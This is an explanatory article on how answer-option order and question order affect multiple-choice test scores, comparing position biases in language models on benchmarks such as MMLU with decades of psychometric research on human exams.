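# Answer-option order in multiple-choice tests of AI models, and what research on human tests explains

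## Multiple-choice items and the kinds of order in them

In a multiple-choice test, the test-taker picks the best answer to each question from a fixed list. Schools, universities and licensing boards use the format because marking is fast and does not depend on who does it. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use it for the same reason. They give a model thousands of such questions and publish the percentage it gets right. The order of the answers has no bearing on which one is correct, but language models sometimes change their answer when someone reorders the list, and their scores can change too. Test researchers have studied order effects in people for decades, and their vocabulary and some of their mathematics also apply to models.

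### One item and its parts

One example of a multiple-choice item is a mathematics question in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and offers four answers: A. 75, B. 76, C. 22, D. 23.

Test researchers call a question together with its answer options an item. The correct option is the key, which in the counting item is 76 because the count includes both 25 and 100. The wrong options are distractors. A good distractor attracts test-takers who make a particular mistake, as 75 attracts those who just subtract 25 from 100. In *ItemSight*, Mondal, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) classify a distractor as functional only if at least 5% of test-takers choose it, and 22 might well fall short of that. The letter before an option is its label, and its place in the list, counted from the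 top, is its position. The key position is the position of the key, which is second in the counting item.

The wording can stay exactly as it is while the arrangement changes. The table shows the item as published and three rearrangements of it.

| What changes | 1st place | 2nd place | 3rd place | 4th place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A. 75 | B. 76 | C. 22 | D. 23 |
| Option order (ordinary shuffling) | A. 23 | B. 75 | C. 76 | D. 22 |
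| Labels, replaced by another series | P. 75 | Q. 76 | R. 22 | S. 23 |
| Labels, scrambled while the texts stay put | B. 75 | D. 76 | A. 22 | C. 23 |

Option order is the order of the answers within one item. Item order is the order of the questions within a test. The counting item can come first or fortieth in a test without any change to its text. According to Hohensinn and Baghaei's *Does the position of response options in multiple-choice tests matter?* (2017), the test researchers Wainer and Kiely used the term "context effect" for whatever an item acquires from its relationship to the other items. Exam boards vary either order, or both, to stop candidates from copying. The Iranian university entrance test that Hohensinn and Baghaei analysed came in four booklets that differed only in option order.

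Shuffling the options breaks some items. "All of the above" makes no sense in first place, and "Both A and B" becomes false once other options move into those positions. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, checked three school and college subjects by hand and rewrote such options before shuffling. Item writers are also commonly advised to list numerical answers in numerical order, and shuffling undoes that order, although the counting item did not follow it to begin with.

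### Position and label move together

Ordinary shuffling moves the option texts and leaves the labels where they are. In the table, 76 moved from the second place to the third, and so from B to C. Four options have 24 possible orders, and the third place is labelled C in all of them. If a model answers C too often, the cause may be the letter or the place. Ordinary shuffling cannot show which, because the two always vary together, a problem statisticians call confounding.

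Chauhan (2026), in *PageRecall*, encountered the problem with a system that answers questions about research papers. Over 50 questions, it answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D, the last option, 22 times. Chauhan asked each question again with the option texts moved to other slots and took a majority vote, which changed four answers and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. Such a vote offsets the preference whatever its source. But because D stayed last in every version, the vote doesn't show whether the preference was for the letter or the position.

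Separating the effect of labels from that of position requires an unusual item. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters, as in the last row of the table, and in another experiment removed them. They measured a model's unevenness as the standard deviation of its percentage correct across items keyed A, items keyed B and so on. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, this was 5.5 points with normal letters, 5.1 with scrambled letters and 1.0 with none. They concluded that labels were a main cause, and that position had a further, irregular effect that depended on the model and the task. This inference is weakened by the fact that removing the letters also changed how GPT-3.5-turbo answered, since it had to write out the option instead of replying with a letter.

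Later experiments suggest a larger role for position. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) used lists of up to 160 candidates and more than one family of models, and found that the preference for early candidates persisted when the index numbers were reversed. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) found an aversion to the first option on a Ukrainian examination for judges, and relabelling the options with Cyrillic letters or digits made almost no difference. This is evidence against a dislike of the letter A itself, though a 1 still marks an option as the first. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) put an identical dash before every option, which left no label to prefer. Because the relative influence of label and place seems to differ between models, one term for both is useful. A position preference is a tendency to choose an option for its place or label, regardless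 of its content.

### Difficulty, discrimination and the Rasch model

Moving the key may make an item easier or harder. The simplest measure of this is the item's difficulty, the share of test-takers who answer it correctly. If 200 people take a test that includes the counting item and 130 of them choose 76, its difficulty is 65%. The name is awkward because a higher figure means an easier item. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) calls the same quantity "facility".

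Discrimination is how well an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Mondal and colleagues compute it from the top 27% and the bottom 27% of scorers on the whole test, which for 200 people means 54 in each group. Suppose 48 of the strong group and 21 of the weak group get the counting item right. The index is twice the difference divided by the number of people in both groups, so here it is 2 × (48 − 21) / 108 = 0.5. Another common measure, the point-biserial correlation, is the ordinary correlation between the score on the item (0 or 1) and the score on the test. Order could affect discrimination as well as difficulty. If the key is in a position that people favor when guessing, weak test-takers gain unearned marks, and the item separates the two groups less well.

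A percentage depends on who happened to sit the test. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model that avoids this by placing the ability of each person and the difficulty of each item on one common scale:

probability correct = exp(ability − difficulty) / (1 + exp(ability − difficulty))

The probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When they are equal, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. On this scale, a higher difficulty does mean a harder item. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. At 65% correct, the odds are 65 to 35, and their logarithm is 0.62.

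Hohensinn and Baghaei fitted an extension of the Rasch model to the answers of 21,641 candidates and estimated that an item was 0.067 logits harder with the key in fourth place than in first. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of answering correctly when the key is first, so that ability minus difficulty is zero. With the key fourth, the difference becomes −0.067. Since exp(−0.067) is 0.935, the chance of a correct answer falls to 0.935 / 1.935, or 48.3%, a loss of 1.7 percentage points. A candidate who starts at 90% loses only 0.6 points, because the probability curve flattens towards its ends. For small shifts, the change in probability is approximately the shift in logits times p × (1 − p), where p is the starting probability. Near 50%, 0.1 logit is therefore about 2.5 percentage points.

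The Rasch model makes no allowance for guessing. According to the formula, a very weak candidate has almost no chance on a hard item, yet anyone who picks one of four options blindly is right a quarter of the time. Säuberli and colleagues use a longer formula with two further numbers for each item, a for discrimination and c for the chance of a lucky guess:

probability correct = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

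With c at 0.25, a candidate whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 50%.

### How a language model sits the test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which developers compare models. MMLU, introduced by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them from free sources, including practice questions for graduate admission and medical licensing exams. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces a harder successor with 12,032 questions in 14 fields, drawn partly from MMLU. Most of its items have ten options and the average is 9.47, so blind guessing scores roughly 11% instead of 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA as a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written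 by experts so that a web search would be little help to non-experts. Its 198 hardest questions form GPQA Diamond, a standard test for the strongest models.

A language model is given a text, called the prompt, and continues it. The MMLU prompt begins with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject being tested. It can then include up to five worked examples with their answers, and it ends with the test item and the word "Answer:". The counting item is a worked example in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, where it appears with its answer, B.

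Worked examples are meant to show a model the format, but they also show it where the correct option has been so far. Nowak and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions out of random words and picked the correct option for each at random, so guessing would score about 25%. They then put the correct option in the same chosen position in the test items and the five worked examples. Every model averaged at least 40%, and some exceeded 95%.

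The readout is how an evaluator turns the model's output into a chosen option. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D as the next piece of text and chose the most probable letter. Säuberli and colleagues did this four times per item, with each option appearing once in each position, and averaged the results. Zheng and colleagues had no access to GPT-3.5-turbo's probabilities, so they took the first thing it wrote as its answer. For MMLU-Pro, the model reasons in writing before it answers, and a program searches the reply for a phrase such as "answer is (B)". If both of the program's search patterns fail, it picks an option at random.

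A readout can also use the text of the options. In cloze scoring, as Alzahrani and colleagues call it, the model receives the question with one option at a time, and the answer is the option whose text is most probable after adjusting for length. Cloze scoring has no option order because the model never receives a list of options.

How the model's answer is obtained and whether the prompt includes worked examples can matter more than which option order is used. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed every correct MMLU answer at A, then at B, and so on, and compared the best score with the worst. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, the gap was 15.3 points when it answered directly. Adding five worked examples widened the gap to 56.9 points. When the model reasoned in writing first, without examples, the gap was 5.1 points.

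Evaluators usually put each item to the model in a fresh context, meaning a new prompt without the earlier items. Item order therefore cannot affect the model's answers, as it can for a person who works through 60 questions in an hour and reaches the later ones tired and half-remembering earlier answers. This holds only if each item has its own prompt. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), models rated a business venture on ten criteria, and the ratings differed depending on whether the ten questions shared one prompt or each had its own.

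Fresh contexts also allow an experiment that is hard to run on people. A candidate who has seen the counting item once will remember it, so researchers give different option orders to different candidates and compare the averages. A model can answer the same item in all 24 orders without remembering the others. An evaluator can then measure how often its answer changes (the flip rate) and whether the changing answers concentrate on one letter (the positional skew). *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) distinguishes these two quantities.

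Zheng and colleagues found gaps far larger than any in the Iranian data. LLaMA-30B, a model from 2023, scored 68.2% on MMLU with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. If we treat the items as equally hard, the difference is 1.1 logits, about seventeen times Hohensinn and Baghaei's estimate for people between the same two positions. An instruction-trained version of Falcon-40B did better with the correct answers at D, scoring 69.1% compared with 38.3% at A. Li and colleagues measured a gap of only 3.6 points for GPT-5.2, a much more recent model, when it answered directly. When a model's score changes after the options are shuffled, is this the effect long known from human tests or something else?

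## How the position of the right answer affects people

When people take a multiple-choice test, moving the right answer to a different position changes the share of correct answers, on average, by at most a few percentage points. The change is largest when people are unsure and have to guess. Most researchers accept both points, but they disagree about which position makes a question easiest. Some find that it is the middle of the list, others the top, and a few find no pattern.

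### Hiding the key in the middle, and looking for it there

The finding about the middle began with a hunch. Yigal Attali, a graduate student who worked at Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation, suspected that people with no idea of the answer drift towards the middle options. Test theory held that they choose at random, as the psychologist who supervised the work, Maya Bar-Hillel (2019), recalls in *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?*

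In *Guess Where*, Attali and Bar-Hillel (2001) found that on single questions, people preferred middle positions to the ends by up to 3 or 4 to 1. Test writers showed a preference of the same size when deciding where to put the correct answer. Bar-Hillel found the writers' preference more surprising, because placing the correct answer at random would leave guessers no pattern to exploit.

The preference for middle options is much weaker over a whole test. Exam boards balance their answer keys, so correct answers are in the middle only slightly more often than at the ends. Candidates also spread their answers more evenly over a series of questions than they do on a single one. Attali and Bar-Hillel measured the remaining preference using only wrong answers, because the test writer decides where the correct answers go. On a typical four-option test, about 55% of wrong answers were on the two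 middle options, compared with the 50% expected if position made no difference.

As a rough estimate of the effect on marks, suppose the keys are balanced and everyone who doesn't know an answer chooses each of the two middle options 27.5% of the time and each end option 22.5% of the time. A guesser is then 5 percentage points more likely to be right when the key is in the middle than when it is at an end. If 40% of candidates are guessing on an item, a middle key raises the share who answer correctly by 2 percentage points. If 80% are guessing, the increase is 4 points.

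The same arithmetic explains why an item discriminates less well between strong and weak candidates when the right answer is in the middle. Suppose 10% of the strong candidates and 70% of the weak ones guess on an item. Putting the right answer in the middle raises the strong group's success rate by 0.5 percentage points and the weak group's by 3.5. The gap between the groups shrinks by 3 points, so a discrimination index of 0.50 falls to 0.47.

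In the journal version, *Guess where* (2003), Attali and Bar-Hillel reported that items in real tests were easier and less discriminating when the correct answer was in the middle than when it was at an end. Hohensinn and Baghaei, who summarise the results, add that both effects were stronger on harder items. We would expect this if guessing is the cause.

### Large exams in which early positions are easier

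Hohensinn and Baghaei found a different pattern in their own data. They analysed an Iranian exam that selects candidates for master's programmes in English studies. The exam has 60 items on grammar, vocabulary and reading, and candidates have 60 minutes to complete it. Each candidate received one of the four booklets at random.

To isolate the effect of the key position, they used the linear logistic test model, which Fischer published in 1973. It keeps the Rasch formula but splits the difficulty of each item into parts that add up:

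difficulty of an item = q₁ × η₁ + q₂ × η₂ + ... + c

Each η is the difficulty of one part, each q is the weight of that part in the item, and c is a constant that sets the zero of the scale. Fischer's model suits problems with several steps. If a piece of arithmetic needs an addition and a division, its difficulty is the difficulty of adding plus the difficulty of dividing. Hohensinn and Baghaei gave each item just two parts, its content and the place of its key:

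difficulty of an item = difficulty of its content + position term

Hohensinn and Baghaei then treated each version of a question with the right answer in a different place as a separate "virtual item", so a question with its right answer first in one booklet and third in the other three became two virtual items. These two have the same content term, so any consistent difference in their difficulty is captured by the position terms. Six questions had the right answer in the same place in all four booklets, which made it possible to put the four groups of candidates on one scale. Hohensinn and Baghaei removed two questions with missing data and several virtual items that fitted the Rasch model badly, leaving 109 virtual items from 55 questions.

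The table shows their estimates, with the first position set to zero. The last two columns convert them into percentage points for a candidate who has a 50% or 80% chance of choosing the right answer when it is listed first.

| Key position | Added difficulty in logits | 95% confidence interval | Points lost from 50% | Points lost from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.011 | −0.005 to 0.027 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
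| 3rd | 0.057 | 0.033 to 0.082 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4th | 0.067 | 0.043 to 0.091 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Questions were slightly harder when the right answer was third or fourth than when it was first, but there was no detectable difference between first and second. Accounting for position improved the statistical model's fit only slightly. Hohensinn and Baghaei concluded that test developers who use up to four options need not worry much about the position of the right answer, provided they randomise it.

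The model makes the strong assumption that the key's position affects the difficulty of every question equally. When Hohensinn and Baghaei compared the virtual items pair by pair, the typical question became slightly harder as its key moved down, but the differences varied between questions. The average of 0.067 logits can therefore include some questions that barely change and others that change much more.

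A larger study, Franco and Povea's *Innocuous Exam Features?* (2024), analysed about 11 million answers from 95,873 applicants to Universidad Nacional, Colombia's top public university. The university's entrance exam keeps the questions in the same order in every booklet but randomises the position of each correct answer. The data came from 14 booklets in two exams. The study's statistical model compared each applicant's answers with that applicant's other answers, and each question with the same question in other booklets, so that differences in applicants' ability or questions' difficulty were not mistaken for an effect of position.

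On the Colombian exam, applicants answered about 44% of questions correctly when the right answer was at A. That share was 0.29 percentage points lower when the answer was at B, 0.37 points lower at C and 2.3 points lower at D. The 2.3-point drop from 44% is about 0.09 logits, not far from the Iranian gap of 0.067 between the first and last positions. Most of the Iranian drop came between the second and third positions, though, while nearly all of the Colombian drop came at the fourth.

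*Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice Items* (Lions and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments within a Chilean national exam that 195,715 people took. The researchers controlled the positions of the wrong options as well as the right answer, which few earlier researchers had done. Five-option questions were slightly easier when the right answer was at A than when it was at E, and Lions and colleagues described the effects as small but systematic.

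A study of a younger group found an effect in the same direction. Hagenmüller (2020), in *On the Impact of the Response Options' Position on Item Difficulty*, applied the linear logistic test model to general knowledge questions answered by 829 students aged 8 to 20. The questions were easiest when the correct answer came first and harder when it was in the middle or at the end.

### Who loses marks, and whether it matters

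In the Colombian data, the position of the right answer affected low-scoring applicants much more than high-scoring ones. Franco and Povea divided applicants into fifths by total score. Having the right answer at D instead of A lowered the success rate by 3.3 percentage points in the bottom fifth and 1.4 in the top fifth. These are drops of 11% and 2% relative to each group's success rate, which implies rates of about 30% and 70%.

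The Rasch curve is equally steep at 30% and at 70%. If position added the same number of logits for everyone, as in Hohensinn and Baghaei's model, both groups would lose the same number of points. The weak applicants lost more than twice as many, so a single position term cannot describe both groups. This fits Attali and Bar-Hillel's finding that position has a stronger effect on hard items, since weak applicants find more of the items hard.

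*The Influence Of Distractor Strength And Response Order On MCQ Responding* (Kiat, Ong and Ganesan, 2018) varied the option order in a real university assessment and found an order effect that did not depend on ability. But it included only 232 students, so a difference between strong and weak students as large as the one found in Colombia would be hard to detect.

Franco and Povea also looked at how a loss of two or three points on one question carries over to exam scores and admissions. By chance, some booklets had more correct answers at D than others. In the mathematics section, an average of 25% of the correct answers were at D, with a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points, or about 1.4 of the 21 questions. Applicants whose booklet was one standard deviation above the average scored 0.025 standard deviations lower in mathematics and 0.01 standard deviations lower on the whole exam.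 They were also 3% less likely to get into their first-choice programme, a drop of about 0.3 percentage points, since fewer than one applicant in ten gets in.

This result is less certain than the effect on individual answers. The share of Ds in the whole exam had no measurable effect on the total score or on admission, and neither did the share in any of the other four sections. Franco and Povea point out that mathematics was the hardest section, where applicants would be least sure of their answers. That is a reasonable explanation, but one effect among five sections could also be due to chance, and the comparison depends on only 14 booklets. The 3% figure is also a little high, because a fall of 0.01 standard deviations should reduce admissions by just under 2% if total scores follow a bell curve.

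### Experiments without a clear direction

Not every study finds that items are harder when the key comes later. According to Hohensinn and Baghaei, Cizek (1994), in *The Effect of Altering the Position of Options in a Multiple-Choice Examination*, randomly gave 759 candidates in a medical certification exam one of two booklets. Each booklet had 20 items to be answered from a single list of 30 options, and only the order of that list differed. Item difficulties in the two booklets had a correlation of 0.99. Some items did change in difficulty, but the position of the key did not predict which ones became harder, and Cizek called the effects "significant but unpredictable". Reviewers often list the study as a null result, but that is true only of the direction of the effect. It is also unclear how well results from a list of 30 options apply to a list of four.

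The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the TOEFL test of English, has studied whether it could shuffle answer options to prevent copying. Golub-Smith (1987), in *A Study of the Effects of Item Option Rearrangement*, tested this on the TOEFL listening section. Shuffling changed the estimated relationship between ability and success on the items. It also changed the equating, the conversion that makes scores from different versions of a test comparable. Golub-Smith advised against adopting it. Wang (2019), in *Does Rearranging Multiple‐Choice Item Response Options Affect Item and Test Performance?*, compared four versions of an ETS test, using equivalent groups of about 1,200 people, and found very small differences.

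Wang's result is compatible with a real position effect, because shuffling a whole test moves some keys down the list and others up, so most of the gains and losses cancel in the total score. Results for individual items avoid this cancellation, but they are noisy. With 1,200 people per group, the difference between two versions of one item has a standard error of about 2 points, as large as the effect of moving the key from A to D in Colombia. To detect an effect of this size, researchers have to group many items by key position and average the results, as the Iranian and Colombian studies did.

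*Los Efectos Posicionales en Ítems de Opción Múltiple* (Serrano-Blaya and García, 2024) has a similar problem. It examined 1,989 items from 64 exams at a university in Madrid and found no relationship between the position of the right answer and difficulty. But it compared different items with right answers in different positions, rather than moving the right answer within the same item, and items differ in difficulty for many reasons. The 727 four-option items provide only about 180 per position. If item difficulties have a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap between two positions would have to exceed 5 points to pass the study's threshold for statistical significance, so a 2-point effect would go undetected.

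### Why the middle in some studies and the top in others

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare. Attali and Bar-Hillel compared the middle positions with the ends, while Franco and Povea compared each position with A. In the Colombian data, the average loss relative to A is 0.33 points for the two middle positions and 1.15 points for the two ends (zero for A and 2.3 for D). Comparing only the middle with the ends would therefore suggest that questions are easier by 0.8 points when the right answer is in the middle, even though they are easiest when it is at A. A "middle advantage" can thus come entirely from a penalty for the last position. This explanation does not fit the Iranian data, where the average is 0.034 logits for both the middle positions and the ends.

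The other part concerns what people do with a list of answers, and there are three main explanations.

Bar-Hillel's explanation is strategic. After the work with Attali, another student, Eran Dayan, studied how people order from menus. Bar-Hillel expected them to favor the middle again, but dishes at the start or end of the list had a small, persistent advantage, both in the laboratory and in a real restaurant. This was puzzling because people read test options one by one, just as they read a menu. Bar-Hillel (2015) resolved the puzzle in *Position Effects in Choice from Simultaneous Displays* by sorting choices into types, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*.

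| Type of choice | Example | Favoured positions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else involved, no reading needed | Identical boxes on a shelf | Middle |
| Nobody else involved, options read in turn | A menu | Ends |
| Two people trying to coordinate | Choosing a meeting place without talking | Conspicuous places, often the first |
| Two people competing | A multiple-choice test | Middle |

Bar-Hillel compares a test to a game of hide-and-seek, in which the writer hides the right answer and the candidate looks for it. The top and bottom of a list are conspicuous, so writers avoid putting the answer there, and guessers, who think the same way, avoid choosing those positions. This account explains why tests differ from menus, but Bar-Hillel developed it to fit results that were already known. It also implies that people should avoid A as well as D, but in Colombia, candidates did no worse when the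 right answer was at A than when it was at B or C.

The second explanation is that people stop reading too soon. Franco and Povea call this "satisficing", which means accepting the first option that seems good enough. A candidate who reads down the list may accept a plausible distractor before reaching the key, and the later the key appears, the more distractors come before it. If each distractor has a 3% chance of ending the search, a candidate who would recognise the key reaches it 100%, 97%, 94% or 91% of the time when it is first, second, third or fourth.

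Some direct evidence supports this. Serrano-Blaya and García describe an eye-tracking study by Holzknecht and colleagues (2020), in which test-takers spent the most time on the first option and progressively less on each later one. Evidence on time pressure from an entrance exam in Colombia also supports it. In the exam for 2020 entry, staff collected the reading and mathematics questions after two hours. Over the mathematics section, the penalty for having the right answer at D grew from 2.2 to 3.5 points as that deadline approached. For 2023 entry, applicants kept all the questions until the end, and the penalty grew less sharply.

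Franco and Povea also tested other explanations for the penalty. If tiredness were the cause, the penalty should grow throughout the exam, but it was about 2 points at the start and back to that level by the last section. Applicants did not leave more questions blank when the key was at D. Guessing probably contributes, but if applicants were only following the common advice to avoid both ends, a key at A would hurt them as much as a key at D. Franco and Povea concede that a guess of C probably cannot be distinguished from a hasty decision that C looks right.

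Premature stopping doesn't fit the results perfectly either. It predicts a fairly even decline down the list, but the drop in the Iranian exam came mostly at the third position, and the Colombian results were almost level from A to C and then fell. A mixture of the two explanations would produce the Colombian pattern. At A, the benefit of being read first would offset the tendency to avoid the ends, while at D both effects would make test-takers less likely to choose the right answer. No one has yet tested this mixture directly.

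The third explanation concerns where test writers put wrong answers, not a preference for any position. Lions and colleagues (2021), in *The Position of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Test Items*, examined 8,800 five-option items from five years of the Chilean university entrance exams, with more than 318 million responses. The most popular wrong answer to an item was most often at C and least often at E, and the reverse was true of wrong answers that fewer than 5% of candidates chose. A smaller set of 421 items from other countries had a similar pattern. The researchers' explanation is that writers list wrong answers in the order they think of them, and the most plausible come to mind first.

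This is a serious problem for the 55% figure, because if the strongest distractors are in the middle, wrong answers will collect there even when candidates ignore position. Lions and colleagues considered the reverse possibility, that distractors only look strong because candidates prefer the middle. They repeated the analysis using only distractors that beat the next one by at least five percentage points, which is more than position effects usually amount to, and the pattern remained.

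The same objection applies to some of the evidence for premature stopping. Franco and Povea report that students in most countries choose the last option less often in PISA, the international school assessment, and that Brazilian students do so in their university entrance exam. They could not establish whether either exam randomises its options. If not, students may avoid the last option because it tends to be the least convincing wrong answer. The Colombian estimate is more reliable because the university assigned the positions of the correct answers at random.

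The position of distractors relative to the key also matters. In the 2023 Chilean experiments, items were easier when the strongest distractor came after the key and far from it. In the study by Kiat and colleagues, as Serrano-Blaya and García summarise it, plausible distractors attracted more students when they came before the key than after it, while the position of weak distractors made no difference. Premature stopping would produce both results, since a distractor can only end the search early if the candidate reads it before the key.

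Serrano-Blaya and García's own data suggest something else, since items in their collection were harder when the strongest distractor was near the end of the list. But the experiments deserve more weight, because this study recorded only the distractor's place in the list, not whether it came before or after the key, and again compared different items. If writers usually run out of good distractors, an item whose best distractor comes last may have several good ones, which would make it hard in any order.

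### Labels and learned preferences

People may also avoid the first and last options partly because of their letter labels. In two experiments reported in *Reducing Position Effects in Guessing from Multiple-Choice Questions*, Palmer and Sauer (2017) replaced letters or numbers with labels that have no natural order, such as dashes or shapes, and people avoided the ends less. This would make sense if an A marks the start of a series in a way that a dash does not. The placement of distractors does not easily explain the result, because changing the labels does not make a wrong answer more plausible. However, this evidence comes from a conference poster and is much more limited than the evidence on key position. Nowak and colleagues' test with identical dashes, described earlier, is the equivalent for language models.

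People can also learn to prefer a position during a test. Serrano-Blaya and García describe a 1962 experiment in which Wevrick used rewards to train students to prefer the second of four positions. The students then found items harder when the correct answer was in a different position. This is the closest human parallel to giving a model worked examples in which the correct option is always in the same position. However, the effect in people is not reliable. Carnegie (2017) gave students a series of items with the correct answer in the same position and found no evidence that this affected their scores.

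## How the order of the questions matters, for people and for models

An item-order effect is a change in how people answer a question, caused by its place in the test or the questions around it, even if its options don't change. An exam board that shuffles both the questions and their options cannot tell which change made a booklet harder.

Dorans and Leary (1982), in *The Effects of Item Rearrangement on Test Performance*, asked whether two groups who answer the same questions in a different order have taken the same test. The answer is usually yes for people, as long as everyone has time to finish. For a language model, it depends on whether the model gets the questions one at a time or all together.

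### How one question affects another

The simplest cause is the time limit. Suppose a test has five questions that take one minute each and five that take three minutes each, and candidates have 15 minutes. A candidate who gets the quick questions first attempts eight of the ten, while one who gets the slow questions first attempts only five. If blanks count as wrong, the second candidate loses marks solely because of the question order.

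Fatigue makes later questions harder, while practice makes them easier because people get used to the format and the type of problem. Both can occur in the same test, and if they are equally strong, the average will show no effect.

Question order may also affect scores by making students anxious. In *Does Item Order or Context Matter?*, an exchange among test researchers, David Andrich advises against putting the hardest items first, arguing that they upset students, who then fail questions they could otherwise have answered.

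Finally, one question can give away the answer to another. Suppose a test includes the earlier counting item, which asks how many numbers there are from 25 to 100, and a question that begins "The average of the 76 numbers from 25 to 100 is ...". Anyone who reads the question about the average first can copy the answer. Such clues fit Wainer and Kiely's term "context effect" especially well, because they depend on which questions are in the test, not just on a question's position.

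The Rasch model gives an item the same difficulty wherever it appears in a test. NAEP's *Context Effects*, part of the technical documentation for a large American school assessment, acknowledges that this is never exactly true. The practical question is whether results for whole groups of students are still accurate enough.

### How large the effect is in people

Question order usually has little effect when test takers have enough time. Cascella, in a working paper for INVALSI, Italy's school testing institute, cites four studies that found no significant effect of item position under conditions such as ample time. In the earliest, Mollenkopf (1950) gave high school students two versions each of a verbal test and a mathematics test. Questions that came early in one version came late in the other, and comparable groups took each version with either a short or a generous time limit.

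Mollenkopf also found that the usual item statistics became unreliable for late questions when time was short. An invented example shows why. Suppose 40 of 100 students work fast, and 80% of the fast students and 50% of the slower ones can answer the last question. With enough time, 62% of all the students would get it right. If only the fast students reach it, the figure is 80% of those who attempt it, or 32% of all students if blanks count as wrong, and neither figure measures how hard the question is for the whole group.

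Later researchers asked more varied questions. The studies in Dorans and Leary's review compared easy-to-hard with hard-to-easy tests, examined whether order affects anxious people more, or moved whole sections. A second review, *Implications for Altering the Context in Which Test Items Appear* (Leary and Dorans, 1985), traced much of this variety to the practical concerns of testing organisations at the time. Hohensinn and Baghaei report that research on item order has found small effects or none, though not unanimously.

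Taşkın (2025), in *Unpacking the Impact of Item Difficulty*, gave 2,131 first-year students at a Turkish university a 20-question English test with a 25-minute limit. Each student received the questions in one of three orders, assigned at random.

| Order of the questions | Students | Average score out of 100 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 712 | 56.1 | 18.6 |
| Easy to hard | 697 | 55.3 | 17.6 |
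| Hard to easy | 722 | 55.2 | 18.0 |

The differences were not statistically significant. The easy-first and hard-first groups differed by 0.13 points, with a standard error of 0.94, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.7 to +2.0. Starting with the easy questions therefore gained the average student at most about 2 points, less than half of one question.

Yet many of the 312 students who later gave their opinions believed that hard opening questions had lowered their motivation or performance. Such questions may well make a test less pleasant without changing the average score. Results on scores differ between experiments. *Context effects on examinations* (Taşkın, Perlini, Lind and Zumbo, 1998) also found no significant difference between the three orders, but Baffoe and colleagues (2024) found that students did better when questions went from easy to hard.

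As with shuffled options, gains and losses on individual questions can cancel in the total score. To measure them, researchers add a position term to the Rasch difficulty, as Hohensinn and Baghaei did for the key. The lecture slides *Position Effects* give the formula and its simplest version, a straight line:

difficulty of an item at place p = basic difficulty of the item + slope × (p − 1)

For example, if the slope is 0.005 logits per place, moving a question from 1st to 41st adds 0.2 logits, or about 5 percentage points when around half of the answers are correct. To estimate the slope, researchers need data in which the same question appears at different places in different booklets. A straight line suits gradual fatigue, but not a time limit that affects only the last few questions. A single slope also assumes that position affects everyone equally. *Modeling Item‐Position Effects Within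 an IRT Framework* describes a method that allows the effect to differ between people, so that some can tire while others warm up.

In *The Effect of the Position of an Item Within a Test*, Dorans and Kingston (1982) studied the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an American admissions test, using item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model. They concluded that if a type of question is sensitive to its place in the test, the questions used to equate scores between the old and new versions should keep the same place in both.

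### The fall in American reading scores in 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) shows what can happen when they don't. NAEP tests a national sample of about 100,000 students aged 9, 13 and 17. Between 1984 and 1986, reading scores fell steeply among 9- and 17-year-olds.

*Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that officials found this hard to believe. The 13-year-olds' reading scores looked normal, and so did the scores in other subjects. Test publishers and state officials had seen no similar fall in their own tests. Investigators even considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing, might have disturbed some students, but this didn't yield an explanation either.

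In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control as causes of the fall in the 1986 reading scores. They could not rule out changes in how NAEP gave the test, and could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data. The new procedure was introduced with a new group of students, so they could not tell from the 1986 scores which had caused the fall. The same difficulty arises when answer options are shuffled, because an answer's label and position change together.

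Rothman (1988) reports in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* that a panel appointed by the Education Department also blamed the test. In 1986, NAEP tested students 22 days earlier than in 1984 and asked them more background questions. The gap between strong and weak readers also widened, and the panel suggested that the testing changes had mainly hurt weaker students. The panel also thought the 1984 scores might have been unusually high, because stricter graduation rules could have led more weak students to drop out before the test.

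One panel member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, disagreed and argued that the decline was real. She pointed to changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics, which could have harmed especially the weak 9-year-old readers. The wider gap between strong and weak readers therefore fits both explanations. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change fast enough to cause such a fall in two years.

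The 1988 assessment gave better evidence, because NAEP used both the 1984 and the 1986 versions. If comparable groups take different versions in the same year, a difference between their scores comes from the versions, not a change in students' reading. Researchers can then subtract that difference from the apparent fall in scores between 1984 and 1986.

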